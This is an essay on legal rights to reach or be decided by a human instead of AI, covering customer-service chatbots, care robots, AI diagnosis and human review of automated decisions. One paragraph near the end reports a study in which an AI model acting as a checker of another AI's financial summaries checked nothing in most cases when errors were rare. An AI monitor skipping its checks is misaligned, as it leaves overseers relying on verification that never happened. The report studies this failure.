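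### Other American attempts

Federal efforts have produced little. In August 2024 the Biden administration promised that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would draft a rule letting customers reach a person by pressing one button. Elliott reports that the bureau never proposed one. In 2025 two senators introduced a bill that would make call-centre agents disclose where they are and whether they are AI, and transfer customers to a call centre in the United States on request. Such a bill protects American jobs at least as much as customers, since a person abroad may be just as able to help.

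On 20 October 2026, New York City's consumer protection department proposed rules against "doom loops" (Brinsa, 2026, *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*). If customers cannot get past a business's automated system to a human, the city would presume that the business is breaking the rules unless it shows otherwise. Customers should be able to join the queue for a human in a single step, such as pressing 0, and hear an estimate of the wait. The rules would also cover older phone menus that don't use AI.

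When no one is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could offer one of seven alternatives, including a contact form or a message with a promised callback time. This is weaker than California's appointment, because a customer may never speak to anyone. But leaving a message would have been enough for one New Yorker, who complained to the city about spending more than four minutes yelling at a pharmacy's phone system when they only wanted to leave a voicemail.

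Brinsa also criticises companies for often counting every chat that never reaches an employee as a problem solved, even when the customer gave up. *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, a post by Unless, a company that sells chatbots, makes the same criticism. Regulators should therefore ask how many customers requested a human and how many reached one, and ignore the number of chats that stayed with the machine.

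### Europe's narrower right and Spain's broader one

The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran explains in *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) that a new right to speak to a human applies only to financial products and services that people buy online or by phone. In July 2026 Irish news outlets reported the right under headlines that suggested it covered all shopping. Wilson (2026), in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, wrote that "shoppers" would have it, and the Connaught Telegraph's *New law gives consumers right to speak to human instead of chatbot* (2026) referred to shopping over the phone.

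The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023), which member states had to apply from 19 June 2026, gives customers a right to human intervention in financial services, which include banking, credit, insurance, personal pensions, investments and payments. According to a summary by the European Parliament, a customer who deals with a chatbot or an automated adviser must always be able to get human intervention before she signs a contract, free of charge and during the trader's business hours. After she has signed, she can ask for it only in justified cases and if it doesn't place an undue burden on the trader. More specific EU rules on explanations can take precedence, so a borrower may have to rely on consumer credit law instead.

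The directive's right is stronger than California's in one way, because the customer must be able to obtain a human, while California requires only a good faith effort to provide one. But the directive sets no time limit. It also helps people most during the sale and much less afterwards, such as when they want an insurance claim paid.

For other purchases, EU law focuses on whether customers can reach the trader. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that Amazon did not have to publish a phone number if customers could contact it quickly and communicate efficiently in other ways, such as online chat. Lawmakers have since required online traders to give customers a phone number and an email address before they buy, but a machine can answer the calls and emails.

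Spain has gone furthest with its customer service law of December 2025, which covers large companies, as well as providers of basic services such as energy, water, transport and telecommunications, and gives them a year to adapt. They may not rely only on automated answers, and a customer who calls can ask for a person. Companies must answer 95 per cent of such requests within three minutes on average. In the staffing example, a company would need 18 agents at a time to answer 95 per cent of customers within three minutes, compared with 15 agents for a limit of 15 minutes. The shorter limit would thus require a fifth more staff, which seems reasonable for services that people depend on.

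The EU as a whole may follow, but slowly. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* reports that the Commission's review of consumer law found no right to demand human contact that applies across all sectors. The proposed Digital Fairness Act could help someone in Pollick's position through its ban on deceptive design, since a button labelled as a way to reach a human is plainly deceptive if it never connects to one. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog adds that the Commission could extend the list of forbidden designs without new legislation, so it could include this one. But the ban would not force a trader that openly offers only a chatbot to hire anyone.

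### Tax returns and residence permits

California's Act binds only private businesses, so it does not help someone who is stuck with a state benefits office. Yet the case for a human is stronger in public services, because someone applying for a residence permit cannot go elsewhere, as an unhappy phone customer can. The Council of Europe committee recognised this in 2020 when it proposed a separate right to a human being's assistance, particularly in public services. A right to assistance goes further than a right to contact, because the person reached must also be able to help.

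People's willingness to use a machine also depends on the subject. In a 2020 experiment in Japan, Naomi Aoki found that people trusted a government chatbot less with questions about raising children than about sorting rubbish. A city could sensibly let a chatbot answer questions about rubbish collection and keep more of its staff for family services.

Spain also has one of the clearest guarantees of an offline route. Under its 2015 law on administrative procedure, individuals can choose at any time whether to deal with public authorities electronically, unless a rule requires them to. Companies and many professionals must deal with them electronically. Officials at registration offices must help individuals who want to file electronically but have no electronic way to identify themselves or sign.

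The words "unless a rule obliges them to" soon led to a dispute. In July 2023 the Supreme Court struck down the requirement to file income tax returns electronically, because the ministry had imposed it on all taxpayers, whatever their circumstances, without a proper legal basis. Parliament's tax law now lets the tax authority remove the paper option if it guarantees help from a human to those who need it. For someone who cannot use a computer, this may well be better than a choice of paper, because a paper form can be just as confusing as a website.

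France's highest administrative court reached a similar position in 2022 on residence permits. The government may require online applications, but it has to help people who struggle with them and offer another route to those who still cannot apply. The French rule protects people who can't use the website, while the Spanish law of 2015 also protects people who don't want to. Spending public money on people who could apply online but prefer not to is harder to justify, although an office that keeps a counter open for those who can't can usually serve both groups.

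An open counter is of little use if people cannot get to it. Spain's ombudsman has repeatedly criticised offices that see people only by appointment, especially if appointments can be booked only online. A law on public services should therefore guarantee some walk-in hours and a phone number that a person answers.

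## Choosing human contact in care and medicine

Someone who phones her bank wants a problem solved, and she loses nothing if a chatbot solves it. A care-home resident, however, may want a nurse's company as well as help with washing. A robot could be programmed to ask how she slept, but nobody would be interested in her answer. So even if the robot washes her well, that doesn't settle whether she should have to accept it.

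Van Est and Gerritsen also mention the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who argues that people cannot hand their responsibility for others to machines. Her argument concerns what society owes the resident and would apply even if the resident preferred the robot, whereas a right to choose has to start from what the resident wants.

### Washing, lifting, talking and watching at night

In 2017, Le Déaut endorsed the rule that robots should do routine care tasks and people should do the emotional and intimate ones. The rule goes back to the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. It is hard to apply because many tasks are both routine and intimate.

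Many people want a person to help them wash, but others would rather nobody saw them naked. Toilets with a built-in wash and dryer already let people with limited reach clean themselves without a carer, and few users would call that dehumanising. In 2014, Cory-Ann Smarr and colleagues showed 21 older Americans a video of a household robot and asked who should help them with various tasks. The participants tended to prefer the robot for housework and a person for personal care such as bathing. The rule may therefore suit most people, but a small study of an imagined robot is weak evidence, and it cannot show what a particular resident wants.

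Lifting seems a better job for a machine because it injures carers' backs, but a lifting machine increases human contact only if it saves time and the home lets staff spend that time with residents. The anthropologist James Wright studied a Japanese care home where staff gave up on a lifting robot within days. Wheeling it from room to room took time that they would otherwise have spent with residents.

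Under Coeckelbergh's rule, conversation should be the last task given to a robot, yet researchers have mostly studied robots as companions. Trainum, Tunis and colleagues (2023), in *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities*, reviewed 69 studies, of which 60 concerned robots for companionship or social interaction and only six concerned robots that help carers with their work. Some of these robots are meant to encourage human contact. Alice, a Dutch care robot, asks people whether they have phoned their family recently. But Le Déaut also saw a danger that a confused person might treat a robot as her grandchild and lose interest in her real family.

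A mattress sensor can replace hourly night checks that wake residents. Some residents may welcome this, but one who is frightened may want someone to open the door. A camera would be more intrusive than the sensor or the checks, and residents who object to it may also want to refuse profiling of their sleep and movements.

Having control over one's care often matters as much as whether a human or a machine provides it. Le Déaut's report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe warns that mechanical feeding could be degrading because it gives people no say in how they eat. But someone who steers a feeding arm herself can eat at her own pace, which a hurried carer may not allow. The report cites a European project's advice that a care robot should announce what it is about to do and let the user cancel the action or switch the robot off.

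Group activities that look routine can involve a good deal of human contact. *Developing an effective care model to empower caregivers* (2026) describes morning sessions in which carers who noticed someone losing interest would move closer, keep eye contact or touch them gently. A home that used a robot to run these sessions would need to provide that attention at some other time.

### What the robot trials compared

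Most studies of care robots are too small or too loosely designed to support firm conclusions. Of the 69 studies that Trainum and colleagues reviewed, only seven were randomised trials and most had no more than 25 participants. Many reported better moods or more social contact. In three, older people preferred human company or sessions led by a person.

One of the largest trials tested Paro, the robotic seal. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) randomised 28 Australian care facilities with 415 residents who had dementia. Residents in some facilities got Paro for 15 minutes three times a week, for ten weeks. Others got the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and the rest had their usual care. On video, the Paro group showed slightly more pleasure and less agitation than the usual-care group, but staff ratings of agitation did not differ.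 The only differences between the Paro group and the disabled-seal group were that the Paro group looked at the seal more and talked more. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from having something soft to hold.

The researchers left residents alone with the seal to isolate its effect, so the trial cannot show whether a 15-minute visit from a person would have done more good.

The pooled evidence has the same problem. *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combined trials that compared robots with standard care. The robots reduced agitation by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect, and also reduced anxiety. They had no clear effect on depression or quality of life. The review lists 15 studies with 705 participants, but several are papers about the same trial, so it covers only nine trials. The anxiety result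 comes from just 102 people. *Artificial intelligence-enabled social robots for facilitating social interactions in patients with dementia* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, July 2026) still described the evidence as inconsistent and fragmented.

People in these trials usually got a robot in addition to their normal care, but the resident who objects to a washing robot faces getting one instead of a nurse.

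*PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults* (Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital trial closer to her situation. In the trial, 45 patients with dementia or delirium had two one-hour sessions with Paro, and 42 others spent the same amount of time with a research assistant. Both groups began with agitation scores of about 9. After 20 minutes the average was 3.9 with Paro and 7.0 with the assistant, but the gap then narrowed to a size that could have been due to chance. Pain scores were also lower with Paro on the first day, though not on the second. A robot can apparently calm some people faster than a stranger can. A familiar carer might do better than either, and the published abstract does not describe what the assistants did with the patients.

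Robots may also help staff. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (2026) studied 85 people with dementia and found that robot sessions three times a week reduced the burden on carers compared with weekly sessions. The improvement in residents' symptoms could have been due to chance. The benefit to staff gives a care home its own reason to hope that residents will choose the robot.

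### Loneliness, robots and chatbots

In *Wired for companionship*, Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025) pooled 19 studies with 1,083 older people and found that social robots reduced loneliness, more so in institutions than in people's own homes. Some of the studies had no control group, but the reported effects were larger in the controlled ones.

The word "robot" can be misleading. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a Japanese trial of a small talking robot, but human operators wrote its replies at all hours, and relatives could send messages through it. The trial randomly assigned 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone to have the robot for four weeks or to get nothing. Loneliness fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group, on a scale from 20 to 80, which was less than half the 7-point difference that the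 researchers had considered meaningful when they planned the trial. Because people were communicating through the robot, the trial is better evidence for human contact through a machine than for replacing human contact with a machine.

Chatbot studies have compared machines with people more directly, though mostly among younger adults. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a short session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as chatting with another person, and more than watching videos. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues ran a longer experiment with nearly 300 new university students. Every day for two weeks, the students exchanged messages with a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a short journal entry. Those who wrote to a fellow student became less lonely, but the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

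These results are compatible if a chatbot relieves loneliness for an hour without giving someone a relationship that grows. Heavy use may even be harmful. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues ran a four-week experiment with 981 people, and those who used a chatbot most ended up lonelier and spent less time with others. However, everyone had a chatbot and decided how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

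This evidence suggests that a care home should not count time with a chatbot as a substitute for visits, especially over months, though it doesn't show that a resident with dementia would be worse off with a machine for company.

### Refusing an AI diagnosis

The bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have argued since 2020 that patients should be able to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They would still let doctors use equipment that contains AI, as long as a doctor makes the diagnosis and the plan. Their reasons are that doctors help patients work out what they value and act on it, that AI systems can be biased and hard to understand, and that a patient may reasonably worry about what medicine will become if everyone relies on AI.

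The third reason, that the right protects citizens as political actors, is the most unusual because it has nothing to do with the patient's own health. Ploug and Holm (2023) make this argument in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* and now treat it as the best justification. A patient could refuse AI as a form of conscientious objection, provided her concerns were rational and she could defend them in public debate. But her doctor would then have to judge her politics, which seems a poor use of a consultation. Respect for her autonomy is a simpler basis and does not require her to explain herself.

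The main reply is that refusing AI may mean worse care. In a German study of 463,094 women, published by Nora Eisemann and colleagues in 2025, radiologists who used AI found 6.7 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not call more women back for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the study was not randomised, but a woman who refused would plausibly give up about a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a cancer found. In a 2024 experiment by Ethan Goh and colleagues, the language model GPT-4 scored 16 percentage points higher on written cases than doctors working without it. Models have improved a great deal since then, so refusing AI probably now means a greater loss of accuracy for many diagnoses.

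On the other side, Ploug and Holm cite an algorithm widely used in American healthcare to choose patients for extra support. Correcting its racial bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A Black patient had good reason to distrust that system, although refusing it would not have got her the extra support.

Doctors may also lose skills when they rely on AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. Other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, it supports the worry about the future of medicine, but it also makes refusing AI riskier, because the patient gets a doctor who is out of practice.

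Ploug and Holm accept that people who refuse AI lose its benefits and cannot correct its mistakes. They therefore add a right to a second opinion, which an independent AI system could provide. A second AI opinion might catch an error, but it would not help someone who wants to see a person. In a talk in Basel, Holm (2024) still listed "human only" care as a possible patient right. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination* describes a later list by Ploug and colleagues, which includes rights to an explanation, to a second opinion, and to give or withdraw consent.

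Separating the analysis from the conversation would help. A patient can have software read her scan and still have a doctor explain the result, ask what she fears most and discuss whether treatment is worth it. Ploug and Holm's first reason supports this conversation much more than it supports an AI-free scan. A right to discuss a serious diagnosis with a doctor would therefore protect most of what people value in human contact, with little or no loss of accuracy. Patients who still want no AI should be able to refuse it once a doctor has told them what they may lose, unless refusing would leave the doctor with only harmful options or take care away from others.

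### Consent and disability rights

Informed consent gives patients a strong right to refuse an intervention, but only a weak right to an alternative. The Oviedo Convention requires doctors to obtain free and informed consent before any intervention and allows patients to withdraw it at any time. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must explain material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would care about it, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. A patient who says she is worried about AI errors therefore has a better claim to be told about them.

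In the *Burke* case of 2005, the English Court of Appeal held that patients cannot insist on a treatment that their doctor considers inappropriate. A care home resident can stop a robot from washing her, since touching her without consent would be unlawful. But by the logic of *Burke*, her right to refuse does not by itself oblige the home to send a nurse instead, so she may end up unwashed.

Article 19 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises disabled people's right to live independently, with access to support that includes personal assistance. In 2017 the committee that monitors the treaty described personal assistance as "human support" that the disabled person directs, including by choosing who provides it and how. This is the nearest thing in international law to a right to a human carer. However, the committee's interpretations do not bind states,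 and governments may introduce much of this support gradually.

The treaty also requires states to promote assistive technology. A disabled woman who is tired of fitting her life around a carer's rota could be more independent with a robot to wash her. Disability rights therefore support her choice of either a human or a robot, and a rule that reserved intimate care for humans would take away the second option.

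### Recording and honouring a resident's choice

A care home should ask before it introduces a machine, and ask about each task separately. Staff should show the resident the machine at work, tell her what data it collects, and offer two options that really exist. "Would you like a carer or this machine to help you wash?" is a fairer question than "You don't mind the robot, do you?" It is better if a relative or an independent advocate asks, because she may not want to disappoint the people she depends on. Her record might look like this:

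| Task | Her choice | If no carer is free | When to ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing | A female carer | Wait until the afternoon, or have a quick wash at the basin | Monthly, or if she seems distressed |
| Getting out of bed | Lifting machine, with a carer beside her | Wait, unless there is danger | After a fall or illness |
| Night checks | Mattress sensor, no camera | No change | After the first week |
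| Company | Visitors, and sometimes Paro | Phone call to her daughter | Each time staff bring Paro |

Dementia complicates the choice of human care because a person's ability to choose may vary from hour to hour. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 offers a workable approach. Staff must assume that she can decide unless they establish otherwise, and they must consider her ability to make this particular decision at this time. Someone who can no longer manage her money may still know who she wants to help her in the bathroom. If she thinks more clearly in the morning, staff should ask her then.

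When a resident cannot decide for herself, staff should consider what she used to want and how she reacts now. Moyle and colleagues obtained written consent from residents, or from relatives if residents could not give it, and still asked for the resident's spoken agreement at every session. Care homes could do the same. If a resident pushes the robot away, staff should stop, even if her daughter has signed a form. The decision is harder when a woman who always said she never wanted a robot now happily strokes a robot seal. Letting her keep the seal does little harm, but if she once refused to be washed by a robot, that refusal should stand unless she now clearly prefers the machine.

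Staff should also ask again when a software update changes what a machine does or records, and she should be able to change her mind at any time.

When too few carers turn up, staff should tell her before the wash is due how long she would have to wait, and let her choose between waiting, a simpler wash and the robot. Accepting the robot once does not change her standing choice. The home should record every exception. If she asked for a carer for 30 washes in a month and got one for only 21, the record would show the manager a staffing problem that a tick in her care plan would not. Whether a shortage can justify refusing her choice altogether depends on how strong the competing grounds are.

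### What residents and patients can enforce

No country appears to have given people an enforceable right to choose a human carer over a robot, though some laws offer partial protection. A 2021 French law requires health professionals to tell patients when they use certain AI devices for diagnosis or treatment, but it doesn't add a right to refuse them. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, so their clients are guaranteed a human therapist but can't choose an AI one.

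Rules on personal care come closer to a right to choose a human. English regulations require care providers to reflect people's preferences, so an inspector could criticise a home that ignored a recorded wish for a human nurse. Under German law on long-term care, providers should, where possible, respect a wish for a carer of the same sex. Lawmakers could add a wish for a human carer to that provision in a single sentence, although "where possible" would leave the protection fairly weak.

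Sweden has the strongest model. Since 1994, people with extensive disabilities have had a right to personal assistance with needs such as washing, dressing and eating. The law defines this assistance as support from a limited number of people, and applicants can challenge a refusal in court. But they generally have to qualify before retirement age, so a woman who first needs help in her eighties usually cannot claim this right.

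## Checking that the human can change the outcome

A borrower who asks her bank for a human decision gets only a letter with an employee's name on it. Unlike a care-home resident who asks for a nurse and can see whether one comes, she can't tell whether the employee studied her application for half an hour or clicked "confirm" after ten seconds. Her right to a human decision does little for her unless someone can find out.

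### Talking, reviewing and deciding afresh

People who ask for a human may want different things. If a computer refuses a borrower a loan, a helpline agent can only talk to her. A reviewer starts from the refusal and asks whether there is a reason to change it. An employee who decides afresh goes through her payslips and debts and reaches his own decision, ideally before he sees the computer's.

Most laws provide only for a review. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), distinguishes human involvement, which happens before a decision takes effect, from human intervention, a review that the affected person requests afterwards. In both cases the human must be able to change the outcome.

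The Council of Europe committee suggested in a footnote to its 2020 study that, where appropriate and feasible, the person who intervenes should not know what the machine decided. This is close to making a fresh decision, and it takes longer than a review because the person cannot start from the machine's work.

### What a reviewer needs

The 2020 study called for a human with a "truly autonomous ability to override" the system, unhindered by lack of time or by automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, even against one's own knowledge. Regulators have since made the requirements more specific. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), also a draft, the human needs the authority to alter the decision, training in the system's logic and limits, and the relevant data. These requirements apply to every decision, so spot checks are not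 enough. Having helped to design the system does not count either.

People who have the formal authority to override a machine may rarely use it in practice. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes software that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much help each unemployed person got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. The advisers changed fewer than one in a hundred of its decisions.

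A reviewer also needs information that the software did not have. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), gives the example of an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late. A human notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day. A reviewer who sees only the clocking-in times can do little more than repeat the calculation. The way the screen presents the case matters too, since a risk score in red may suggest fraud before the reviewer has read anything. The AP published final guidelines in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

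To be competent, the bank's reviewer has to understand both lending and the software. If nobody understands both, the AP suggests using a team. The AP sets no minimum time per case, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it warns against daily targets. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess themselves, recommends a maximum workload for each shift.

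Freedom to disagree is the hardest condition to secure. The 2020 study warned that the human can become a "crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a machine he barely controls, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Zuiderveen Borgesius had described how people may be tempted to follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. If managers blame an employee when a loan he approved against the computer's advice goes unpaid, but never blame him for a wrongful refusal, he will soon learn to refuse. Under the EDPS checklist, institutions should therefore look for the underlying causes of a failure instead of a scapegoat, and let staff halt a suspect system without fear of reprisal.

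Targets can have the same effect as punishment. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software calculated debts for people on benefits, and employees were supposed to check them. According to the EDPS, managers cared more about the number of debt notices than their accuracy, and many employees sent them out without reviewing them properly.

### How often people catch the mistakes

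In 2022 the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He wanted agencies to show that their form of oversight works before relying on it. Most of the later evidence supports him, although people do better in some settings than others.

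Experiments with deliberately wrong advice show automation bias most clearly. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

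Explanations do not reliably help people reject bad recommendations. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

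The results are better when the task is to check documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people on court claims against debtors who had not responded. The hardest check was whether the creditor had sued in time, given the date of the last payment. People working alone got this right 78 per cent of the time, and AI assistance raised the figure to almost 90 per cent. The assistance made little difference to checks that people already found easy. When the AI was wrong, assisted reviewers tended to do slightly worse than people working alone. This suggests that AI can help a reviewer find facts in a file with a fairly small increase in overlooked errors.

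Findings from studies of people at work also vary. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding a score could require a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could check the score against other information.

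British hiring managers seem to do much worse. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers said their recruitment software only supported human decisions. But the ICO often found evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a manager reads the "green" applications and rejects the "red" ones after a glance. Those rejections are solely automated decisions, even though the manager issued them.

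Human reviewers can fail to remove mistakes and bias, and can also add their own. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but not bias based on nationality. According to the EDPS, participants also tended to put their company's interests before fairness, so training them to spot bias might not be enough.

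Judges often override algorithms too much. In American bail decisions, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did better on both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, also reports that some judges outperform algorithmic recommendations. A court would benefit from knowing who they are, but publishing individual scores could put pressure on judicial independence.

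The same review describes an experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. People may hold on to an answer once they have given it. Asking reviewers to decide first could therefore protect them from automation bias, but it may also make them ignore good advice.

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, a human and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the human was better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. A bank whose software is more accurate than its staff should therefore not assume that human review will improve its decisions.

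Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked financial summaries drafted by another AI, some of which contained one planted error. When only 2 per cent of drafts contained an error, the model checked nothing in three out of four cases. When it could look up only one figure, it caught about a third of the errors.

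### An audit of 10,000 refusals

In a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. These figures don't show what the checks achieve, so an audit has to find out.

Suppose a bank's software refuses 10,000 loans in a year, 800 of them wrongly, and employees review every refusal. If they overturn 300 of the refusals, or 3 per cent, at least 500 wrong refusals still stand. The number is higher if some of the refusals they overturned were correct.

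| Wrong refusals among the 300 overturned | Wrong refusals that stand | Wrong approvals added | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 200 | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| 150 | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| 24 (the number expected if reviewers choose at random) | 776 | 276 | 1,052 |

Review reduces the number of mistakes only if more than half of the overturned refusals were wrong. An applicant can end up with a debt she cannot repay after a wrong approval, or without a boiler after a wrong refusal, so she and the bank may weigh these mistakes differently.

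The bank should log the overturn rate, but this figure means little alone. A rate of 3 per cent would be excellent if the software had made only 300 mistakes and the reviewers had found them all. The rate also depends on which refusals the bank counts. If the bank reviews refusals only on request, and 300 of the 600 people who ask succeed, it can report an overturn rate of 50 per cent even though at least 500 wrong refusals still stand, mostly affecting people who never asked.

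Minutes per case show whether a proper review was possible, but an average can hide cases that were barely reviewed. If reviewers spend 30 minutes on each of 1,000 borderline cases and ten seconds on each of the other 9,000, the average is just over three minutes. The bank should therefore report how many cases got less than, say, one minute. A long time doesn't prove that a review was careful, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

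The bank could test reviewers' attention directly by slipping 100 invented applications into the queue, each with a refusal that it knows to be wrong, and counting how many they catch. If they catch 60, they must still be catching a smaller share of real errors, because 60 per cent would mean 480 correct overturns and the reviewers made only 300 overturns in total. Either the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, or the reviewers recognised the test. The bank should also plant some correct refusals, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by overturning everything.

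Planting many errors can also make reviewers look better than they are. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for target objects in cluttered images missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained a target, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Planted errors should therefore be about as rare as real ones, so tests have to run for longer.

In practice the bank would not know how many mistakes there were, assumed above to be 800. It would have to estimate the number by asking experienced staff to decide a random sample of refusals afresh, without seeing the software's answer. The EDPS checklist gives a 10 per cent sample as an example. In a sample of 1,000 refusals, the bank would expect to find about 80 errors, which would put the true total between roughly 630 and 970. Even 630 is more than twice the 300 decisions that the reviewers changed.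 The sample should include approvals too, as the checklist recommends, because otherwise nobody will notice loans that the software should have refused.

The borrower is unlikely to see these figures, but a regulator could demand them. A judge could also ask for them if the bank argues that its decisions are not solely automated. If the bank has kept no logs, the judge should be slow to accept that the human involvement was meaningful.

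### Huq's case for a better machine

If human review works this badly, a right to it may be the wrong goal, as the American legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He found that none of the justifications he considered, including accuracy, participation and getting reasons, supports a general right. Humans make mistakes and hold prejudices too, and the reasons they give may not be their real ones. For decisions that machines are technically able to make, Huq would usually prefer an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would also deal with discrimination, privacy and due process.

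In statistics, a system is well calibrated if its estimates match what happens. Of the borrowers it gives a 12 per cent risk of default, about 12 in 100 should default. An auditor can check this on thousands of past cases, which is rarely possible with a single loan officer. The audit example also supports Huq, because reviewers who overturn refusals at random leave applicants worse off as a group than the software alone would. The bank might do more good by spending the reviewers' wages on finding out why its software makes 800 mistakes.

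But calibration cannot be the only test. The bank that priced loans by district was perfectly calibrated too, although it ignored the borrower's clean payment record. A right like Huq's would also have to cover how well the system distinguishes between people and which data it may use.

The dignity-based reply is that people are owed more than accuracy. Shany mentions the concern that algorithms treat people as "data shadows" instead of whole persons. The Council of Europe committee thought people should in principle be able to choose not to be subject to decisions made or informed by AI that can significantly affect their lives. This argument is strongest when the decision passes judgment on someone, as a criminal sentence does, or when an asylum claim depends on whether an official believes the applicant. It is weak for a phone contract, where a human clerk would probably have looked only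 at the customer's credit record. Human review also does little for dignity if the reviewer spends only ten seconds before clicking to approve the machine's decision.

A second reply is that people want to be heard. Partly, they want to provide information that the decision-maker may lack. The borrower may know that she has repaid a debt or that an illness explains a missed payment. AI can now read such explanations and ask sensible questions about them, so this is a stronger reason to give people a chance to explain than to give them a human listener. But some people also want to be heard by someone who could understand what an illness does to a family's finances. That matters most in decisions where excuses and mercy are relevant, such as stopping someone's benefits, dismissing an employee or excluding a child from school, and little when software calculates a tax bill from undisputed figures.

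Accountability supports human decisions most strongly when the state uses force. A court can question an official, and voters can remove a minister. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that those who judge should be open to judgment, as a juror could one day be a defendant. A machine can never be in that position. Accountability is a weaker reason to have a human decide each loan, because the managers who chose the software should answer for 800 wrong refusals. Making a junior reviewer sign each refusal would create the crumple zone that the 2020 study warned about.

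### Whether people find humans fairer

In another survey that the ICO cites, 91 per cent of British adults were concerned about computers making important decisions about them without human input. Experiments suggest that this concern depends heavily on the task.

In 2018 Min Kyung Lee asked Americans how fair they found decisions at work made by either a manager or an algorithm. They rated the two about equally fair for assigning tasks and setting shifts, but rated the algorithm less fair for hiring and judging performance, which they thought required human skills. A likely reason, David Newman and colleagues found in 2020, is that people think algorithms ignore the context and personal qualities that numbers do not capture.

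Theo Araujo and colleagues got a different result with 958 Dutch adults, who often rated AI decisions in media, health and justice as highly as those of human experts, and sometimes higher. The cases were imaginary, so the participants had nothing at stake. People whose own loan applications had been refused by software might rate its decision lower, but they might also do so if a human had refused them.

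In experiments by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, participants thought proceedings before a human judge were fairer than those before an AI judge. They also thought proceedings were fairer when there was a hearing, and an AI judge that offered one could seem about as fair as a human judge who did not. A bank could therefore make its automated refusals seem fairer by letting applicants explain themselves, but this would be a real improvement only if their explanations could change the result. A criminal court should keep its human judge even if the public came to prefer the machine, because a prison sentence should come from someone who can answer for it.

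## Deciding when other grounds override a refusal

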